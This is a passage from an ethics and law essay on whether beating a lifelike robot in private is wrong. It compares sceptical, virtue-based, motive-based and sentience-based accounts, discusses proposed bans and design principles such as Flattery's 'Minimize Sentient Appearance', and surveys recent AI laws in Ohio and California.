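Sceptics see no reason to call any treatment of a robot cruel. Coghlan, in *Can you be cruel to a robot pet?*, describes their view that robots are mere things, onto which people project the qualities of animals or humans. Navon (2021) isn't a sceptic, but *The Virtuous Servant Owner* offers an explanation for this projection. People are "wired" to respond to things that move by themselves, make eye contact and gesture. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, says such behaviour pushes our "Darwinian buttons", so that we imagine there is somebody there.

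From this a sceptic can build a strong argument:

1. People feel distress whenever something moves and cries like a hurt animal, whether or not it can feel.
2. So they would feel that beating a robot dog was wrong even if nothing wrong were happening.
3. A feeling that people would have in either case is no evidence that something wrong is happening.
4. In real cases, damage to someone's property, offence to onlookers or the waste of a useful machine explains whatever is wrong.
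5. So there is no good reason to think that the private beating is wrong, except perhaps as waste.

The feeling would then resemble an optical illusion. Two lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them the same length, but people trust the measurement. The waste from smashing a working robot dog would be about as bad as the waste from smashing a working dishwasher.

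The sceptic can also explain why people think badly of the owner. In ordinary life, a man who enjoys making things cower is probably dangerous, so it makes sense to be wary of him. When a philosopher stipulates that this man will never hurt anyone, people stay wary out of habit and mistake their wariness for an insight into his character.

But a reflex set off by lifelike behaviour can't fully explain the intuition. Someone who reads about the private beating doesn't see or hear a robot. A robot can also lurch the same way whether an engineer kicks it to test its balance or a sadist kicks it for pleasure, yet people are likely to judge the two kicks differently. So the intuition depends at least partly on the kicker's purpose.

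A sceptic could call this a reflex too, since people notice malice as quickly as they notice pain. But the origin of a reaction doesn't show that it is mistaken. Sympathy for a yelping dog is just as automatic, and it is usually right, because the dog is in pain. The critic of the private beating needs a similar reason that would hold even if nobody had the reflex.

The only remaining possibility is that delight in suffering is bad in itself, even when the suffering is imaginary. Suppose a man spends his evenings imagining his neighbours' deaths and enjoys it, but will certainly never harm them. Anyone who finds nothing bad in his enjoyment has no reason to condemn the owner of the robot dog, but if his enjoyment is bad, the owner's may be too.

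Many people will probably say that the daydreamer has an ugly trait but does nothing wrong. Ross's distinction between right acts and good motives lets them say the same about the man with the bat. The sceptic would then be right that the act isn't wrong, but mistaken about the man's character. To condemn the act as well, a deontologist needs something like the rule against acting on a wish for suffering, and has to explain why swinging a bat is worse than daydreaming. Perhaps it is worse because the man chooses to indulge the wish, but people can also choose to daydream.

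### Murder in video games

People condemn some pretended wrongs more than others. Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, points out that few people object to murder within a computer game. One might defend it on the ground that nobody actually dies. The same defence would cover a game that simulates the sexual abuse of children, since nobody is actually abused, yet most people think it would be wrong to play one. Gamers must either find a relevant difference between the two or treat them alike.

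Some proposed differences don't explain our judgments about robots. IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma* reports Christopher Bartel's suggestion that simulated child abuse is a form of child pornography, whereas simulated murder is not. Even if he is right, that difference can't explain why it seems worse to beat a robot dog than to shoot a character in a game.

Another answer is that beating a robot in private and simulating wrongdoing in a game are both wrong. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that simulating wrongdoing is wrong whether or not it damages the player's character or behaviour. If this holds outside games, a deontologist could use it to object to the private beating without considering what the owner enjoys. But the principle would also imply that millions of people who play such games harmlessly are doing wrong, and most people would sooner doubt the principle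 than accept that.

Ali (2015), in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma*, thinks it is a mistake to judge whole categories, because some simulated murders are wrong and some simulated child abuse is not, depending on the context in which the game presents the act. *Splintering the gamer's dilemma* (2020) looks for the psychological basis of the dilemma and finds that people have very different expectations about the two kinds of act. Assumptions about motives, which its subtitle mentions, seem to matter a good deal. People assume that a player shoots a guard to get through a door, but they find it much harder to think of an innocent reason for wanting to simulate child abuse.

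If assumptions about motive explain much of the difference, the man with the bat is hard to defend, because he bought his robot in order to beat it and has no other goal that the beating serves. A player who has won the level and stays behind to make a wounded character beg is similarly hard to defend. But *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* (2022) suggests that non-moral norms may explain the remaining difference in people's reactions. A sceptic could say the same about robots and attribute the reaction to the beating to a sense of decency or taste.

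### Actors, toys and stress tests

The accounts agree about many ordinary cases, such as those in the table where the player shoots to win, the actor plays a torturer on stage, the child takes apart a crying doll to see how it works, and the engineer kicks a robot to test its balance.

| Account | Man with the bat | Player | Actor | Child | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty requires harm (Delon) | Not cruel | Not cruel | Not cruel | Not cruel | Not cruel |
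| Enjoying "torture" is a vice (Sparrow) | Vicious | Usually innocent | Innocent | Innocent | Innocent |
| Vice through social recognition (Cappuccio and colleagues) | Vicious | Probably innocent | Innocent | Depends on her bond with the doll | Exempt |
| Universal law test, narrow maxim | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Rule against acting on a wish for suffering | Forbidden if he wishes the robot could feel | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
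| Rule against simulating wrongdoing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted |
| Sceptical view | Permitted, apart from waste | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, apart from waste | Permitted |

Only the accounts that factor in what a person enjoys or wishes for imply that the man with the bat is at fault and the other four are not. That is a point in their favour for anyone who shares the usual intuitions, but not for a sceptic, who thinks we should give up the intuition about the man with the bat.

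These accounts are harder to apply when motives are mixed. An actor may find that he enjoys playing the torturer too much. If he would perform the scene anyway, because it is in the play, he isn't acting on a wish for suffering, but Sparrow might still worry about him. If he took the part only to enjoy the screams, he would break the rule at every performance, even though the audience would notice no difference.

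Children are a difficult case for a different reason. Suppose a five-year-old girl keeps hitting the crying doll to make it cry. If she thinks the doll is in pain, she is in one way closer to real cruelty than the man with the bat, because she is trying to hurt something. But she may only be fascinated that she can make it cry, and at five she hardly has a settled character for the act to express. Delon's essay opens with lines by Victor Hugo, whose speaker says that he was a small, cruel child and that every man on earth could begin his life story this way.

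## How a rule against cruelty to robots could be worded and limited

People who agree that nobody should beat a robot dog may still want different rules if they have different reasons. Those reasons determine which robots a rule covers, whether it applies at home, and what counts as breaking it.

Under the principle of solidarity in the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Abrassart, Bengio, Chicoisne and colleagues, 2018), the development of AI "should not encourage cruel behavior toward robots" designed to look or act like humans or animals. The researchers consulted citizens and experts before writing the declaration.

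The clause is about developing AI, so the man with the bat would not breach it by beating his robot dog, but the company that sold him the dog might. The glossary does not define "robot" or "cruel", and it is unclear what would count as encouragement. A company that advertised its robot dog as fun to beat would clearly be encouraging cruelty, but a company might not be if it made its dog yelp so that children would handle it gently, then found that some customers enjoyed the yelp.

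The bigger problem is the lack of a definition of cruelty. If cruelty requires a victim who suffers, as Delon's definition does, nobody can be cruel to an unfeeling robot and the clause forbids nothing. Abrassart and colleagues put the clause under their solidarity principle, which concerns the bonds between people, rather than their well-being principle, which covers all sentient beings. This suggests that the worry is about human relationships.

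### What property and animal welfare law leave out

Flattery gives two reasons why laws against damaging property aren't enough to prevent cruelty to robots, even though most robots belong to somebody. These laws are meant to protect owners from loss, not to stop anyone from becoming crueller. They also let people destroy their own things, so a man may beat his own robot in private, just as he may smash his own car windows.

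Animal welfare law restrains even an animal's owner. In England and Wales, section 4 of the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, as it stood in 2007, makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering if the person knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that this was likely. But the Act doesn't cover the robot dog, which isn't an animal and doesn't suffer. It covers vertebrates, and the government can extend it to invertebrates only on scientific evidence that they can feel pain or suffer, and nobody has such evidence about a robot with a recorded yelp.

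Flattery points out that a legislature could protect animals for a different reason. A community of strict Kantians who thought dogs had no moral status might still forbid people to beat their own dogs, for the sake of other humans. A law protecting unfeeling robots from their owners could have the same purpose.

### Banning violence only in public

The legal scholar Kamil Mamak thinks a legislature could ban some violence against robots without deciding whether robots have moral status. In *Should violence against robots be banned?* (2022), he suggests the wording "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment," which would leave private violence against robots legal.

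Mamak's model for a ban is the law on public decency. In Poland, his main example, people may go naked or drink at home, but the law restricts both in public because passers-by may find them unpleasant to see. He argues that people also find it unpleasant to watch someone attack a lifelike robot, even if they know it feels nothing, so a consistent legal system would restrict that too. In a book chapter on the mistreatment of robots, Mamak says the ban would be for the sake of humans, not robots. Offenders would get a reprimand or a fine, but no criminal record.

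Mamak chose the word "life-like" so that anyone could tell by looking whether the ban protects a robot. Darling wants to protect social robots, but a stranger can't always tell whether a robot has a social role. Mamak's rule wouldn't protect a sophisticated robot that looked like a loaf of bread. It wouldn't protect chatbots either, because it covers only public places, which lawyers generally understand as physical ones. Mamak also exempts unintentional violence and artistic performances.

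This wording has some odd results. One of Mamak's examples is K5, a security robot that a drunk person knocked down and repeatedly kicked in California in 2019. K5 is a rolling cone, so it might not count as lifelike. But an engineer who kicks Spot to test it in a car park visible from the street would seem to break the rule, since her kick is deliberate and isn't art. Mamak would need to add an exemption for testing.

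Sweeney opposes legal bans on harming robots and argues that repulsion alone doesn't justify restricting anyone's freedom. Many people dislike visible tattoos, but a liberal society doesn't ban them. She adds that if viewers' distress were reason enough for a ban, violent sports such as boxing would have to be banned too. Boxing is a poor comparison with Mamak's case, because spectators choose to watch it, whereas someone waiting for a bus doesn't choose to see a man attack a robot dog. Tattoos are a better comparison, since bystanders don't choose to see those either.

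Mamak could reply that violence upsets far more people than tattoos do, but he admits that researchers need to find out which restrictions the public would accept. He cites a survey in which online users mostly opposed rights for robots but favoured protecting them from cruelty. Sweeney accepts laws against public urination and indecency because she finds it plausible that these acts cause significant indirect harm. She doesn't think the same is true of seeing someone damage a robot, since onlookers know that nothing is in pain.

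Mamak also thinks his ban might lead people to take robots more seriously as moral beings, because laws can change moral opinion. He acknowledges that anyone who thinks robots don't deserve such consideration could reject the ban for this reason.

### Four draft rules

Mamak's ban deliberately leaves the private beating alone. A rule that applied at home would need another justification, and each of the main candidates leads to different wording:

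- *Protecting other people.* Do not make a habit of doing to a lifelike machine what would hurt a person or an animal, unless you have a good reason.
- *Duty to oneself.* Do not treat something as if to make it suffer, if this noticeably dulls your sympathy for beings that can suffer.
- *Motive.* Do not act on a wish that something should suffer for its own sake.
- *Possible sentience.* Do not do to a machine what would seriously harm it if it could feel, unless you have a good enough reason or can reasonably regard the chance that it feels as negligible.

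The rule for protecting other people mentions a habit because the cruel habits argument is about regular mistreatment. It doesn't require proof that a particular owner has become more dangerous, because nobody could measure that reliably. The word "reasonably" in the sentience rule, like the phrase "ought reasonably to have known" in the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, would prevent an owner from excusing himself by refusing to think about whether his robot might feel.

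### How the rules apply

All four rules allow an engineer to kick a robot every day to test its balance. But the rule for protecting other people allows this only because she has a good reason, since a robot that falls over can injure someone. If Flattery is right that people can wear away their sympathy by suppressing it, whatever they believe about the robot, her daily kicks might affect her more than one evening of hitting a robot with a baseball bat would. The rules about motive and duty to oneself don't require the safety justification, because she doesn't want the robot to show pain.

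The owner who beats a cowering robot dog only once, in private, doesn't break the rule for protecting other people. He doesn't break the duty to himself if his sympathy is undiminished. The motive rule forbids even a single beating, but only if he acts on a wish that the dog could feel it. The sentience rule permits the beating because he knows the dog only plays recorded yelps.

The attack on hitchBOT caused far more public anger than any private beating could. Frauke Zeller and David Smith built the robot, which was basically a phone in a roughly human-shaped shell, and sent it hitchhiking to see how people would treat it. After crossing Canada and Germany, it set off across the United States in July 2015. About two weeks later, somebody destroyed it in Philadelphia. Mamak cites an analysis of Twitter posts suggesting that people saw the attack as morally corrupt.

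Even so, the four draft rules give little basis for condemning the attack on hitchBOT. As far as anyone knows, the attack was not part of a habit. hitchBOT couldn't cower, so there was no display of pain for the attackers to enjoy, and there was no serious chance that it could feel. The motive rule would apply if the attackers wished it could suffer, but vandals may want only a laugh or some notoriety. The attack is easy to condemn under property law, because the robot wasn't theirs.

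Mamak's ban would also apply if hitchBOT counts as lifelike. But he wants to protect people from what they see in public places, and many of the people who were upset learned of the attack online. If nobody was passing at the time, enforcing the ban would not have prevented any passer-by from seeing the attack.

A chatbot has no body, but a user can still threaten it until it pleads with him to stop. Neither Mamak's ban nor the Montréal clause, which mentions only robots, covers this. Limiting the rule to robots is hard to defend if the aim is to protect people, because Tey and colleagues' evidence that dealings with machines can carry over to humans involved a language model. The draft rule therefore refers to machines and forbids such abuse if it is habitual. The sentience rule is also harder to dismiss here than for a recorded yelp, which is why Anthropic lets some of its models end abusive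 conversations.

| Rule | Engineer tests a robot's balance | Owner beats a cowering robot dog in private | Strangers destroy hitchBOT | User abuses a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property law | Permitted if her employer owns the robot | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Mamak's public ban | Permitted indoors, unclear in the street | Permitted | Forbidden if hitchBOT is lifelike | Permitted |
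| Protecting other people | Permitted, for a good reason | Forbidden if habitual | Permitted if not habitual | Forbidden if habitual |
| Duty to oneself | Permitted | Forbidden if it dulls his sympathy | Probably permitted | Forbidden if he wants it to plead and this dulls his sympathy |
| Motive | Permitted | Forbidden if he wishes it could suffer | Forbidden if they wished it could suffer | Forbidden if he wishes it could suffer |
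| Possible sentience | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Depends on the chance that it feels |

A single private beating can be wrong only under the rules about motive and duty to oneself, and both depend on the owner's state of mind. Courts often infer intent from conduct, but two owners could beat their robots in exactly the same way and differ only in whether they wished the robots could feel it. These rules therefore suit conscience and upbringing better than criminal law. Kant likewise thought that a state could compel outward acts but couldn't compel anyone to adopt an end.

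People can disapprove of beating a robot without making it illegal. In one of Sweeney's examples, a parent teaches a child to destroy all his teddies in a series of sacrificial ceremonies. This is legal, but it isn't good parenting. Friends and relatives can criticize a man for how he treats his robot dog, but only if they find out about it.

Sparrow suggests that thinking about what our actions reveal about us might give us reason to control our tempers with machines, or to "give military and police robots in public streets the boot". Someone who topples a police robot to protest against surveillance probably doesn't want it to suffer, so a rule based on motive would permit the act, even though it would break property law.

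### Why not ban alcohol too

The rule for protecting other people is easier to turn into law, because a court can establish that someone repeatedly attacked lifelike robots. But it depends on the principle that people should avoid whatever makes them more likely to treat others badly. If the law enforced that principle everywhere, it would presumably have to ban having more than one or two alcoholic drinks, as well as stressful jobs such as policing.

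Flattery takes this objection seriously but doesn't think it rules out legal protection for some robots. He replies that the argument is mainly about robots that look and act very much like humans or other sentient animals, so it doesn't support banning all use of robots, "let alone pilsners and police officers". He adds that many other moral principles, and arguments for protecting animals, face the same difficulty, because it is always hard to decide how much of morality should become law.

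His point about lifelike robots doesn't fully answer the objection. It limits which robots the law would protect, but the objection is to the principle used to justify protecting them. If a small risk to other people is enough to ban beating a robot dog, it is still unclear why a similar risk isn't enough to ban drinking a third beer.

A better answer is to compare the risk with what people would lose under a ban. Societies need police, so they train and supervise officers instead of abolishing the job. Many people drink without hurting anyone, and most countries focus on particular dangers such as drunk driving. The man with the bat would lose very little by giving up his hobby, so a much smaller risk might justify restricting him.

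The comparison with alcohol also limits how severe the restriction can be. The evidence that alcohol contributes to violence is far stronger than any evidence that cruelty to robots does. A legislature that lets people drink at home would struggle to explain why it imprisons them for beating their own robots there. It might justify a small fine, but enforcing even that would require finding out what people do in private, and searching homes would be a serious intrusion to prevent an unproven risk.

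Any such law would also need exceptions. Sweeney mentions PARO, a robot baby seal that keeps dementia patients company. Fining a confused patient for hitting it would be absurd. She worries more generally that rights for social robots would create regulatory obstacles to useful work in health and social care.

### Making fewer robots that seem to feel

Flattery thinks anyone who accepts the cruel habits argument should consider how robots are designed before considering punishment. On that argument's assumptions, a lifelike robot has no moral status but creates a new risk to humans. Protecting it by law would mean introducing the risk and then trying to manage it. People can avoid this risk by building something else, which they can't do with animals.

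He therefore proposes a principle called "Minimize Sentient Appearance", under which designers should, other things being equal, "minimize the appearance of sentience in robots with which humans will interact". He prefers this to legal protection because he thinks it would reduce the risk more effectively and avoid a contentious change in the law. He also thinks Anderson's precautionary standard, on which "any chance" of harm to humans is enough, should apply before lifelike robots become widespread.

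The principle allows exceptions, since a lifelike robot might provide otherwise impossible health care or even help some people improve their characters. PARO is a plausible exception, since a companion that patients couldn't respond to emotionally would be of little use to them. Flattery is concerned with robots whose appearance makes people react involuntarily as if the robots could feel. He doesn't expect designers to prevent every emotional attachment, since people have treated robot vacuum cleaners and even rocks as pets.

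A manufacturer could easily apply the principle to Sparrow's robot dog by leaving out the cowering and the cries. The principle is harder to apply to Spot, because the frantic leg movements that disturbed viewers kept the robot upright. Engineers couldn't remove them without making it worse at walking.

The principle also assumes that the robots can't feel. If engineers built one that might, hiding its signs of distress would make matters worse, because its owner would have less reason to suspect that he was hurting it. Someone who supports the rule on possible sentience should want the robot's behaviour to indicate whether it feels anything, whereas Flattery recommends fewer misleading signs of feeling. Both aims count against giving a robot dog recorded yelps, but they could conflict over a robot that had learned to protect its body.

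### Owing robots nothing

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, also recommends limits on what people build, but for different reasons. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), as Flattery describes it, she argues that robots should be property with no rights. She thinks using today's robots as slaves wrongs nobody because they aren't conscious. She also thinks treating robots like people dehumanizes actual people and diverts care and resources from them.

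Bryson grants that engineers might one day build a robot that could suffer. She thinks they shouldn't, or at least shouldn't build one that people could own, because designers have an obligation not to create robots that their owners would owe anything to.

The robot dog meets this requirement, because it feels nothing and, on Bryson's view, its owner owes it nothing. But it conflicts with Flattery's principle, which is about how a robot seems to people. A robot that could suffer but never showed it would satisfy Flattery's principle as worded, but Bryson would object to anyone owning it. To avoid both problems, designers would have to build robots that neither feel nor seem to feel.

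### Letting people see the machinery

Margaret Boden, Bryson and their colleagues offer a third approach in *Principles of Robotics* (2017), which Flattery also discusses. They say designers shouldn't deceive vulnerable users to exploit them, and should make a robot's "machine nature" transparent. For example, a company might sell a lonely customer a robot that appears to love him, then use his affection to sell him upgrades. Abrassart and colleagues address a similar concern in a separate clause against imitating humans in ways that could lead people to confuse AI systems with humans.

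According to Flattery, a manufacturer could satisfy Boden and colleagues by giving the robot a translucent panel that shows its circuits, or instructions for finding such a panel. This would help someone who might otherwise believe the robot had feelings. But the man with the bat already knows his dog is a robot, and it would still cower when he hit it.

Whether transparency is enough to protect other people therefore depends on the earlier dispute about beliefs and behaviour. If Sweeney is right, an honest label may provide most of the protection. If Flattery is right, the label will provide little, and the manufacturer should remove the robot's cowering behaviour.

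None of these design principles removes the wish that the motive rule condemns. A silent robot may disappoint a man who wants something to suffer, and it makes his wish harder to indulge, but he will still have the wish.

### Recent laws on AI

Some recent proposals would bar AI systems from legal personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also declare them nonsentient. Such a law alone wouldn't settle how people may treat robots, because the law can protect something without making it a person. England, for example, punishes people who cause dogs unnecessary suffering, though dogs aren't legal persons there.

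The declaration that AI systems are nonsentient could matter more. It would be awkward for Ohio to adopt a law because robots might have feelings while officially declaring that they don't. But the declaration wouldn't conflict with Mamak's ban or the rule for protecting other people, since neither depends on robots having feelings.

California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. If a reasonable person might mistake a chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it isn't one. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. These duties protect users and don't restrict what they may say to a chatbot. Like the translucent panel, the required notice corrects a false belief that someone who deliberately abuses a chatbot may not have.
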